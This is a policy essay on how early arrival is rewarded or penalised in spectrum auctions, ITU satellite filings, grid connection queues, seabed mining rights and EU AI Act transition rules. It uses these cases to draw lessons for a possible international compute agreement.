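The FCC's simplest remedy was to cap the mobile spectrum one company could hold in an area at 40 megahertz. A cellular company already had at least 20, so it couldn't buy one of the new 30-megahertz licences in its own city. It could still bid elsewhere, which is why telephone companies did so well in 1995. Excluding only the local incumbent was enough to bring in competition. Most cities had started with two mobile networks, but by about 1999 areas with three-quarters of the population had at least five, according to an FCC letter. Extra spectrum made this possible, so the cap was only partly responsible.

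The FCC set aside a group of licences, called the C block, for small businesses and companies owned by women or minorities. It also gave them bidding credits, which are discounts on the winning bid. A credit is worth little if every bidder has one. With a 25% credit, a bidder who thinks a licence is worth $75 million can bid $100 million, but so can its rivals, so the winner still pays about $75 million. Bazelon and colleagues found that competition was strong enough to raise bids by roughly the value of the credits.

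A more serious problem with the set-aside was that winners could pay over ten years at low interest rates, with only interest due for the first six. A company could therefore bid high, wait to see whether the licence became more valuable, and go bankrupt if it didn't. C-block winners promised $10.2 billion, or about $40 per resident, compared with about $15 in the earlier auction. Two winners defaulted immediately. Pocket Communications, the second-largest winner, sought bankruptcy protection while owing $1.3 billion on 43 licences.

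The FCC resold many of the returned licences in 1999. Kansas PCS, a small company that had won its licence in the original sale, complained to RCR Wireless that the same area had now sold for less than $1 per resident, and that nobody would lend it money as a result. A company that waited three years got the same right for a fraction of the price. This is one of the clearest cases of early arrival being a disadvantage, and it happened because licence values fell sharply.

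Large companies also found ways to qualify as small ones. In the auction that ended in 2015, two firms partly owned by the satellite television company Dish won about 300 of the 734 licences in a block designed partly for small companies, according to Telecompetitor. The FCC later decided that Dish controlled both and refused the two firms $3.3 billion in credits.

It is hard to say whether the remedies helped small companies overall. The FCC told Congress in 1997 that 484 of 608 winners belonged to the favoured groups, but that figure doesn't show how much spectrum they got or kept. In December 2005 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that auctions had done little or no harm to prices, investment or competition, but that the evidence on small businesses was less clear.

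### Orbits and the ITU's queue

Satellites need frequencies that other satellites are not using in the same part of the sky. Governments claim them on behalf of their companies through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. A government first sends general information about a planned system, then a detailed coordination request. Priority depends on the filing date. Operators of a later system must negotiate with operators of earlier ones and avoid interfering with their satellites, even if those satellites have not been built yet.

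The operator then has seven years to bring the frequencies into use. A single satellite used to secure the claim for a whole constellation, a group of satellites working together. In 2019, governments closed that loophole by setting deadlines for deploying the remaining satellites in the main frequency bands that internet constellations use.

Filing a claim with the ITU costs little compared with a satellite, since the ITU charges fees only to cover processing. The low fees have long attracted claims from parties with nothing to launch. Around 1990 Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. It kept some of them and rented them out.

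Governments also reserved some capacity for states that would arrive late. In 1988 they agreed on a plan that gives every ITU member at least one geostationary position, with frequencies to cover its own territory. A state can leave its share unused for decades without losing it, so one that launches thirty years after another has the same right. The plan covers only certain frequencies, and no similar plan exists for low orbits, where the large internet constellations fly and access depends on place in the queue.

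### Two hundred thousand satellites

In the last week of December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites in 14 constellations. Two of these, CTC-1 and CTC-2, had 96,714 satellites each, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Hill reports in *Weekly Wrap* that the institute behind them was registered only on 30 December and has no website. In 2020, China had filed for about 13,000 internet satellites.

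CGTN called the two filings the largest on record, but Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021. Rwanda had launched almost nothing by then, so the size of a filing evidently has little to do with the filer's ability to build the satellites.

The table shows what the deadlines would require of CTC-1, assuming the seven years began when China filed.

| Deadline | Satellites needed in orbit | If the operator has fewer |
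|---|---|---|
| End of 2032 | 1 | It loses the claim |
| End of 2034 | 9,672 (10%) | The claim shrinks to ten times the number in orbit |
| End of 2037 | 48,357 (50%) | The claim shrinks to twice the number in orbit |
| End of 2039 | 96,714 (all) | The claim shrinks to the number in orbit |

To keep both claims in full, China would need more than 19,000 satellites in these two constellations by the end of 2034, more than all the working satellites in orbit when it filed. But it would lose very little by falling short. If CTC-1 had 1,000 satellites by then, it would keep a claim to 10,000, with a priority date of 2025. An operator that had filed for only 1,000 would have to file again for the other 9,000 and go to the back of the queue. The deadlines eventually remove excess claims, but they don't give anyone a reason to file for less.

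*The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026) concludes that the filings are strategic, because no near-term launch plan could be so large. According to Altagrove, China's radio regulator replied that filing is routine and that every operator must file two to seven years before launch. Both can be right, since the same batch included modest plans. China Mobile filed for constellations of 2,520 and 144 satellites a few months after getting a licence for satellite phone services, which looks like ordinary preparation. The two giant filings are much better evidence that a queue that is cheap to join draws speculative claims, though nobody outside China can rule out that the institute means to build a large part of them.

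American companies make very large requests too. In January 2026 the FCC approved another 7,500 satellites for SpaceX's Starlink network, and SpaceX then asked the FCC for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centres. If companies ever move much AI computing into orbit, filing dates could affect which of them have room there.

### The queue for electricity

AI companies already have to queue to connect data centres to the electricity grid. Grid operators traditionally handled requests in order of arrival, and joining the queue cost little more than the technical study. In Britain, contracts for large new users of electricity rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026) by Ofgem, the energy regulator. About 73 gigawatts of this was for some 315 data centres, while the whole country's peak demand was 45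 gigawatts. About 2 gigawatts of data centres had been connected, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026).

Ofgem finds that land becomes much more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection. Some developers therefore apply for many sites, hoping to sell one. Between May 2024 and August 2025, other projects totalling at least 9 gigawatts changed their requests from batteries to data centres. Any that kept their places in the queue could be ahead of companies that had always planned data centres but applied later.

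Britain has replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served" for its main queue for grid connections, which is mostly power stations and batteries. Projects must now show, for example, that they have rights to their land, and power stations and batteries must also fit national energy plans. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) reports that the queue fell from more than 700 gigawatts to 283. Most of what lost a fixed date did so because developers opted out of a firm offer, which suggests that many had never been close to building. But the shorter queue did not make the grid grow faster. Of 340 advanced projects that had been promised protection, 210 will still have their dates or connection points changed.

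The reform did much less for data centres, because they had to show only that they were ready. By February 2026 some were waiting up to eight years. In July Ofgem proposed that developers of data centres above 40 megawatts pay a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, which they would get back when they connected and lose if they gave up. They would also have to show progress, for example by naming a credible customer and ordering equipment that takes a long time to make.

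Suppose a developer would gain £50 million from a 100-megawatt site if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. When joining the queue is almost free, even a 2% chance of success is worth £1 million, so the developer joins. With the lowest deposit, £23.75 million, joining pays only if the chance of success is above 32%. With the highest deposit, the chance must be above 59%, which would also deter genuine but risky projects. Satellite operators face no comparable loss when they miss an ITU deadline.

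The deposit and the progress checks would also apply to projects already in the queue, so an early claimant could not keep its place on the old terms. But testing for readiness also rewards early arrival. Google or Microsoft can name itself as the customer and buy transformers years ahead, while a new company has to find a customer before it has a connection date to offer. The test therefore shifts the advantage from the first companies to file to those that can afford to build first.

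Other countries are changing their queues in different directions. In June 2026 American regulators told grid operators to speed up connections for data centres (Stan, 2026, *FERC fast-tracks data centre grid connections*). In October Finland put data centres of 10 megawatts or more behind other users unless they generate power locally (Udinmwen, 2026, *Finland strips big data centers of automatic grid priority*), so a large data centre without local generation can be connected after users who applied later.

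## Seabed mining: first claims, reserved areas and states that stayed out

Regulators already control the radio frequencies and grid connections they allocate, but nobody controlled the deep seabed when companies began exploring it in the 1960s and 1970s. The companies were looking for polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, found four to six kilometres down. One of the richest fields is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

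In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the seabed outside national waters as the common heritage of humankind, according to the United Nations' *Mineral resources*. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea wrote this into law. Under the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025), no state or company can own any part of the international seabed. The rights to its minerals belong to "mankind as a whole", and the Authority, based in Jamaica, manages them on mankind's behalf. It must share the proceeds fairly and pay particular attention to developing countries.

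A strict reading of this rules out rewarding early arrival. But by 1982 several governments and companies had already spent tens of millions of dollars on exploration, and negotiators wanted the treaty to include them.

### What negotiators promised the pioneers

The conference that adopted the Convention on 30 April 1982 also adopted Resolution II, which protected "pioneer investors" and allowed three groups to qualify for that status.

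| Who could qualify | Minimum spending | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One investor each from France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union | $30 million | 1 January 1983 |
| Four consortia with members from eight industrial countries, including the United States, Britain and West Germany | $30 million | 1 January 1983 |
| Investors from any developing country that signed the Convention | $30 million | 1 January 1985 |

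Investors had to spend at least a tenth of the money on locating and surveying the area they wanted, and the states behind them had to sign the Convention. An investor that had spent $25 million by April 1982 had eight months to spend the rest of the required amount, so the cut-off date gave late starters a small reason to hurry.

Registration gave a pioneer the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Greece. The pioneer had to give up half of this area within about eight years but could keep the more valuable half. Pioneers would also have priority over everyone except the Enterprise, the Authority's planned mining company, when the Authority issued production permits.

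Priority in production could have been very valuable, because the Convention capped seabed mining to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. In the first year of mining, the cap would equal five years' growth in world nickel consumption, plus 60% of the growth after that. If the world used 1 million tonnes in the year the calculation starts from, and consumption grew by 3% a year, the cap would be about 180,000 tonnes. The Enterprise was entitled to two sites, one with 38,000 tonnes set aside for it, and no site could produce more than 46,500 tonnes. If the Enterprise used all its rights, about 96,000 tonnes would remain, enough for two more full-size mines. Pioneers would take both, and a newcomer with the same equipment would have to wait for consumption to grow.

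In return, a pioneer had to pay a $250,000 application fee and $1 million a year, train the Authority's staff and promise to share its technology.

Seven pioneers registered, according to the International Seabed Authority (2024). Six came from India, Japan, France, the Soviet Union, China and South Korea. The seventh was Interoceanmetal, a joint organisation of Cuba and several eastern European states. None of the four Western consortia registered. The United States had voted against the Convention, Britain and West Germany had abstained, and all three refused to sign it.

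The promise probably helped to secure signatures, since an investor could not register unless its state had signed. But it did not secure ratification. An investor's exclusive rights began at registration, while its state had to ratify only once the Convention was in force and the investor had applied for a contract. The states behind the pioneers therefore lost nothing by waiting. India, Japan, France, Russia, China and South Korea all ratified after governments rewrote the terms in 1994.

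### Site-banking

Pioneers and later applicants also had to give up part of what they had found in return for their rights. Under this rule, known as site-banking, the applicant divides the area in two and the regulator chooses which part to reserve.

1. The applicant surveys an area large enough for two mines and divides it into two parts of equal estimated value.
2. It gives the Authority all its data on both parts.
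3. The Authority's expert commission checks the estimates and recommends which part to keep.
4. The applicant gets a contract for one part, and the other goes into a "site bank".
5. The Enterprise decides whether it wants to use the reserved part. If it doesn't, a developing state, or a company that one sponsors, can apply for it.

An applicant that split its area into parts worth $60 million and $40 million would expect the Authority to take the better one, so it should split the area evenly. This incentive works only if the Authority can tell what each part is worth, and the data are uneven. The Authority found that explorers had taken samples 10 to 15 kilometres apart in some places and up to 100 kilometres apart in others.

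Applicants prefer not to contribute a reserved area when they have a choice. For two other kinds of deposit, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, the Authority lets them offer a stake in a future joint venture with the Enterprise instead. Every sulphide applicant has done so, as have three of the four crust contractors. Offering a stake costs them nothing now, and the venture may never be formed.

An early applicant keeps some rights over the area it gives up. If the Enterprise wants a partner there, the applicant has first refusal. The applicant can also apply for the area if the Enterprise has not done so within 15 years of the area being reserved or of the Enterprise starting to operate independently, whichever is later.

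### Who has used the reserved areas

By 2024, applicants had put about 1.39 million square kilometres of nodule fields into the site bank. Contractors sponsored by seven developing states had obtained 502,411 square kilometres (36%) of that area.

| Sponsoring state | Joined the Convention | Contract signed or granted | Area (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru | 1996 | 2011 | 74,830 |
| Tonga | 1995 | 2011 | 74,713 |
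| Kiribati | 2003 | 2012 | 74,990 |
| Singapore | November 1994 | 2015 | 58,280 |
| Cook Islands | 1995 | 2016 | 71,937 |
| China | 1996 | 2017 | 72,745 |
| Jamaica | 1983 | 2021 | 74,916 |

States gained nothing by joining the seabed mining regime early. Jamaica was among the first to ratify but received the most recent contract, and the other six states joined after the 1994 rewrite.

Developing countries lost surprisingly little by starting late. Each pioneer ended up with 75,000 square kilometres, and six of the seven contracts in reserved areas are nearly as large. The latecomers also inherited survey data that others had paid for. A late applicant from an industrial country gets no such help and has to find two new sites in the areas earlier applicants left.

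China has benefited as both an early and a late arrival. Its pioneer kept one half of an area and gave up the other. Years later China Minmetals, a state-owned company, applied as a developing country's contractor and took some of its blocks from the half the pioneer had given up.

How much small states gain is harder to judge. The Convention requires a company in a reserved area to be under the effective control of a developing state, but the contractors for Nauru and Tonga belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose shareholders would probably get most of any profit. Inside Climate News' *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company's Bid to Exploit Metals* reports that Surangel Whipps Jr., the president of Palau, told the Authority's assembly in July 2025 that the company's promises of riches for small islands "have proven false".

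Reserving part of the resource suits the seabed because nodules keep their value until a latecomer is ready to mine them. Chips lose their value within a few years, so a compute agreement that copied the site bank would have to reserve permits or a share of each year's new production instead of a stock of chips.

### How the hold-outs got a better treaty

The U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994) contains the Clinton administration's account of why the United States had stayed out. Successive governments liked most of the Convention, including its rules on shipping and fishing, but objected to its mining rules. The other major industrial countries stayed out for similar reasons.

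By September 1994, 65 states had ratified, enough for the Convention to enter into force that November. Most were developing countries, so the Authority would open with few members able to fund it or mine the seabed. Talks on a compromise had begun in 1990. By then the Cold War was ending and commercial mining looked distant, so supporters of the original terms were giving up benefits that nobody expected soon. In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted the Implementation Agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

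| | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Cap tied to nickel consumption | No cap |
| Technology | Contractors had to transfer it | Developing states buy it on commercial terms, with help if they can't |
| The Enterprise | Member states had to fund its first mine | No duty to fund it, and it must start with joint ventures |
| Payments by contractors | $1 million a year from the start, then a royalty of 5% rising to 12%, or a lower royalty plus 35% to 70% of net proceeds | Rates similar to those for mines on land, and an annual fee only once production starts |
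| Council decisions | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | A majority in any of four groups of states can block a major decision |

Under the simpler of the original payment plans, a company selling $500 million of metal a year would have owed the Authority $60 million a year from its eleventh year of production.

The Agreement also let the Western consortia catch up with the pioneers. A consortium qualified if its sponsor certified $30 million of spending and it had done substantial work before the Convention entered into force. That cutoff fell almost twelve years after the original deadline. The consortium's contract had to be "similar to and no less favorable than" a pioneer's, and if its terms were better, the Council had to improve the pioneers' terms too. Abolishing the production cap had also abolished the queue in which the pioneers had priority.

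The oddest concession was a guaranteed seat on the Council, the Authority's executive body. The seat is available to the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention entered into force. That state is the United States, which has never joined but would keep its right to the seat even if China's economy overtook its own.

The table compares what different states ended up with. The areas are for nodules only.

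| State | Joined | Position by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1983 | A member with access to reserved areas, under terms it has not accepted |
| France, a pioneer | 1996, after signing in 1982 | 75,000 km² |
| Germany, which refused to sign in the 1980s | October 1994 | 74,724 km², from 2006 |
| Britain, which refused to sign in the 1980s | 1997 | 57,720 km², from 2013, and 74,919 km², from 2016 |
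| United States | Never | No contracts, and a Council seat if it joins |

France and Germany are the fairest comparison because they are similar in size and wealth. France signed early and its investor registered, while Germany held out, yet their contract areas now differ in size by less than half a percent. France had exclusive rights years sooner, but nobody has mined commercially, so it has spent money over those years without producing any metal. The contracts last 15 years and can be extended by up to five years at a time. Unprofitable mining conditions are enough to justify an extension.

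Egypt did worse than it would have if everyone had kept to the treaty it ratified. It is one of 17 early ratifiers that have not accepted the 1994 changes, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Selected Decisions and Documents 30th Session* (2026). The UN requires members to apply the two texts as one, with the newer text prevailing where they conflict, so these states in effect belong to a different treaty from the one they ratified.

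In terms of the join-or-wait condition, founder's terms gave early joiners almost no benefit, while the hold-outs gained a lot by waiting. They could do so because they were rich countries with mining companies. Nobody would have reopened the negotiations for Mali if it had refused to ratify until the terms improved.

### Nauru's deadline

One of the 1994 concessions protected miners against members that might delay the rules indefinitely. If a state says one of its companies intends to apply to mine, the Council has two years to finish the regulations. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" any pending application, using the treaty's principles and whatever rules exist.

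The first company to apply could have an advantage, because it might get approval under a few general principles, while an identical company that applied after the regulations were finished would have to meet all of them.

Nauru triggered the rule in June 2021, which set a deadline of 9 July 2023 (IDDRI (2023)). Engineering News' *UN to start taking deep-sea mining applications this July* reported that, a few months before the deadline, the Council had drafted a decision to let companies file applications from that day, but members still had to discuss whether they could delay approving them. Nauru's request put pressure on the Council but could not make its members agree, and the Council missed the deadline. The Authority still has no finished mining code, and nobody is mining commercially under its rules.

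### The American queue

The United States cannot sponsor companies for contracts with the Authority because it never joined (Keating-Bitonti 2022, *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*). It has its own licensing law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress passed as an interim measure until an international system was in place (Congressional Research Service 2026, *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*). The law was still in force in 2026.

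In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the Act. Five days later The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for two exploration licences and a permit to mine 25,160 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, according to DLA Piper's *Deep sea mining uncovered* (2025). The mining area matches a block that the company had been exploring as Nauru's contractor. An area that the Authority had set aside for developing countries is therefore now also claimed under American law.

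Under American law, the first company to submit a substantially compliant application for a seabed area secures a "priority of right" over it, as JD Supra's *A New Era for Deep Sea Mining* explains. An equally qualified company that files a month later has to look elsewhere. The compliance test should keep out some empty claims of the kind that fill the ITU's satellite queue, but a company gains priority before the government has approved anything. That priority has no force against a company with a contract from the International Seabed Authority.

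Other companies have also applied. In June 2026 Deep Sea Minerals Corp. said it had passed the compliance test (Schuler 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*), and several applications were pending by September. In January the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining together, so an early filer can now reach the mining stage sooner.

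On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying The Metals Company's exploration application. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says NOAA gave the public no chance to see the environmental studies. In November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

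On 19 November, the United States auctioned leases for seabed off American Samoa under a different law. The area is under American jurisdiction, so the Authority has no role there (Earthjustice's *Breaking Down Deep-Sea Mining Regulatory Authority*). A private company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). The sale's legal position is uncertain because a judge had already thrown out the fisheries agency's approval (The Northern Miner's *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific*, 2026). The United States sells exploration rights to the highest bidder in its own waters but gives priority to the first filer in international waters.

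### What an outside option is worth

The 1994 Agreement offered the United States a permanent seat, a share in a veto and recognition of its companies' old claims. The United States still didn't join, partly because it could issue licences itself. Its companies could also get contracts through foreign subsidiaries. UK Seabed Resources belonged to the British arm of Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, when it won its two contracts with the Authority under British sponsorship.

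However, an American permit is worth less than a contract that everyone recognises. The Convention bars its members from recognising claims made outside its rules, and the International Seabed Authority (2025) says that mining without its approval would break international law. The Authority has opened an inquiry into unilateral mining, and Center for Biological Diversity and Greenpeace's *Outside the Rules* urges it to cancel the contracts of companies that take part. If it did, The Metals Company could lose the areas sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The company also needs partners in countries that belong to the Convention, such as Allseas, the Swiss-based owner of its mining ship.

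A state outside an AI agreement could fall back on its own chips. The United States could leave a compute agreement and keep most of the world's computing power, so a founder's seat or a generous baseline might do as little to keep it in as the seabed offer did. But American chip companies rely on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. If those governments supplied only members, leaving would hurt the United States far more than staying out of the seabed treaty has.

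## Licences: transition periods, compliance costs and existing developers

Unlike a seabed contract, a licence to sell an AI model doesn't exclude other developers. An early developer can still gain, either by escaping a rule that binds later developers or by spreading compliance costs over more customers. It can also lose, because regulators often spend the most time on the first applicant.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, has the most detailed rules on who counts as early. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, can release them without permission but must document them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission can fine developers or have a model withdrawn. The Act comes closer to licensing for "high-risk" systems, such as software that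 screens job applicants. Before selling one, a company must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the rules.

### Extra time under the AI Act

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the articles that set the transition rules. The table includes the dates that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, moved or added.

| Type of AI | Early if on the EU market before | What the early party gets |
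|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-made |
| High-risk systems, by use (such as hiring) | 2 December 2027 | Exemption until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (such as lifts) | 2 August 2028 | Exemption until the design changes significantly |
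| High-risk systems for public authorities | Same dates as other high-risk systems | Until 2 August 2030 to comply |

Suppose two companies finish identical general-purpose models in June 2025. Company A releases its model in the EU on 15 July and company B on 15 August.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Must comply | By 2 August 2027 | From its release |
| Risks a fine for not complying | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2026 |
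| Data it has already trained on | Need not retrain the model if that is impossible or too burdensome, but must explain why | No such allowance |
| Its own later versions | Keep the 2027 deadline | Must comply at once |

Company A formally gains almost two years to comply but only one year of extra protection from fines, because the Commission could not fine anyone before August 2026. However, the law firm Simmons & Simmons warned in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) that private parties could sue over new models immediately, so Company B did face another risk in that first year.

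If compliance costs €3 million to set up and €1 million a year to maintain, the delay saves company A a little over €2 million. A company that earns €5 million a month from its model would lose more than that by holding the model back for two weeks, so the saving is a weak reason to change a release date.

The relevant date is when a company first makes the model available in the EU, under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that launched in the United States in July 2025 and in the EU that September would miss the cutoff, as would one that finished training in June but waited until August to release.

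The row on later versions comes from guidelines by the European Commission (2025), which treat everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model. Company A could therefore release an improved version in 2026 and keep its 2027 deadline. An outsider that adapts company A's model can't always keep that deadline. Another law firm, Clifford Chance (2025), interprets the rules to mean that anyone who significantly changes an old model after the cut-off date must follow the rules for the changed version. Under the guidelines, a change usually counts as significant if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

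Simmons & Simmons argued that every modified version should inherit the extra time, partly because many small businesses depend on adapting other companies' models. The Commission instead gave it to the original developer, so an early builder has an advantage over companies that build on its work. The Commission also promised "particular consideration" for companies that had not released a model in the Act's riskiest class before August 2025. That should help newcomers, but it is at officials' discretion, whereas company A's deadline is set in law.

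### Whether developers hurried

If the extra time had been valuable, developers would have rushed to release models in July 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the cut-off, as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) points out. It could have secured an extension to 2027 by launching a week earlier, though GPT-5 may not have been ready. Google released Gemini 3 that November, and Mistral released its 3-series models around the start of December. These few cases can't replace a proper test, which would compare the number of releases just before and after the date with the same weeks in other years.

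OpenAI seems to have paid attention to the date when fines became possible. Its training data summaries, starting with the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), give both the model's release date and the summary's date.

| Model | On the EU market | Summary dated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days after release |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 97 days after release |
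| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 1 day before release |

The summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are both marked as first versions and date from the last week before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the Commission gained that power, and its summary was on time. Three documents from one company are limited evidence, but they suggest that the date when enforcement starts matters more than the date when a duty starts. If so, company B's disadvantage in its first year was mostly theoretical.

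Smaller developers have said little about the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Among more than four million project descriptions, a million discussions and 70 million notes on changes, it found just over 1,500 items that mentioned the Act. Most compliance statements dealt with who was responsible, not how the developer complied, and some developers claimed that the Act didn't apply to them. The study counted mentions, so it can't show whether anyone moved a release or what compliance cost.

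### Permanent exemptions and a date that moved

A private company's system that is sold before the rules for high-risk systems apply stays exempt for as long as its design doesn't change significantly, and the exemption covers copies sold later. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough. A company that sells a single copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment, while a rival that sells its first copy of an equivalent tool on 3 December must complete the assessment.

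The Omnibus also moved the cut-off dates. It postponed the rules for systems such as hiring software by 16 months from 2 August 2026, and those for systems in regulated products by a year. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Companies that had paid to comply on time got little for it, while those that had done nothing gained 16 months to sell their first unit before the cut-off. Companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare.

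### American power plants

The clause about design changes has a precedent in American air pollution law. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, regulators set emission limits for coal-fired power plants whose construction began after 17 August 1971. Older plants were exempt unless their owners modified them in ways that increased pollution. Congress expected the old plants to close eventually, but the exemption made them cheaper to run than new ones, so owners had a reason to keep them open.

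Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, used records from 44 private electricity companies between 1969 and 1983 to estimate how regulation affected the age of the companies' equipment and how that age affected emissions. They found that regulation raised the average age of the equipment by about three years, or a quarter, but they found no significant effect of age on emissions.

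The exemption lasted long after that. The GAO reported in 2012 that generating units in service by 1978 produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 but 75% of the sulphur dioxide from that generation. Per unit of electricity, they emitted more than three times as much sulphur dioxide as newer units. Some of the gap would exist under any rule, because old plants are less efficient.

Owners also had a reason to avoid improving their plants. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, studied coal plants around 1999, when the government began suing companies that had upgraded old plants without meeting the newer standards. They found signs that plants at greater risk of a lawsuit cut their capital spending, but no clear change in fuel efficiency.

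The owner of an exempt AI system would have the same reason to leave it alone. Suppose an improvement to a hiring tool would earn €200,000, but the tool would then have to meet rules that cost €300,000 to comply with. The owner of an exempt tool would skip the improvement, while an owner who had already spent the €300,000 on compliance would make it. However, AI products age much faster than power stations, and a company that froze its design in 2027 might have few customers left by 2030. Exempt systems are more likely to survive where customers rarely switch, as with software inside lifts or other machines that last for decades.

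### What compliance costs firms of different sizes

Compliance costs can favour early arrivals when they are largely fixed, because a company that already has many customers pays less per customer. The best-known estimate for the AI Act comes from a study for the Commission by Renda, Arroyo, Fanni and colleagues (2021). *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* estimated the cost of each task the draft law would require. A company without a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for design and testing, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The upper set-up figure is 16.5% of a year's sales for a company that sells €2 million a year, and about 0.03% for one that sells €1 billion.

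These forecasts were made before the law existed. The Omnibus has since let all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality system, which only the smallest could do before. The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher. Developers with sales below €500 million therefore all face the same €15 million maximum, which is still a larger share of sales for smaller companies, though the Commission can choose a smaller fine.

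Evidence on actual compliance spending comes from regulation in general. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses records of workers' occupations from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each employer's wage bill spent on complying with government rules. The share averaged 1.34%. It rose with employer size up to about 500 employees and then fell, probably in part because small companies are exempt from some rules. Such exemptions help a start-up begin, but may leave it with the highest compliance costs relative to its wage bill just as it grows large enough to challenge the leaders.

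European privacy law offers another comparison. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used when the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. A week later, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They mostly kept the largest ones, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect faded by the end of the year but lasted in advertising. Large suppliers gained even though the law applied to everyone, perhaps because websites trusted them to comply.

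Compliance may cost too little to matter for developers of the most expensive AI models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development costs. That is plausible when one training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the estimate doesn't apply to a business selling a hiring tool.

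### Thresholds and who is first in line

Lawmakers can avoid burdening small developers by covering only large models or large companies. American states have mostly done this.

| Rule | Training compute | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose models | Above 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | None | Applies |
| EU, extra duties for "systemic risk" | Above 10^25 FLOP | None | Applies |
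| California, basic duties | Above 10^26 FLOP | None | Applies |
| California, full duties | Above 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million a year | Applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million a year | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | None | Proposed in Congress |

California's SB 53 requires the larger companies to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All developers above the compute threshold must report serious safety incidents and publish a model report when they release a new model or substantially change an old one. Models released before the law took effect in January 2026 therefore need no model report until their developers substantially change them, which is a mild form of grandfathering. New York's law imposes similar duties.

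The federal proposals go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing a covered model unless they took part in a government testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. In September, outsiders still could not tell which models the administration's unpublished testing framework covered.

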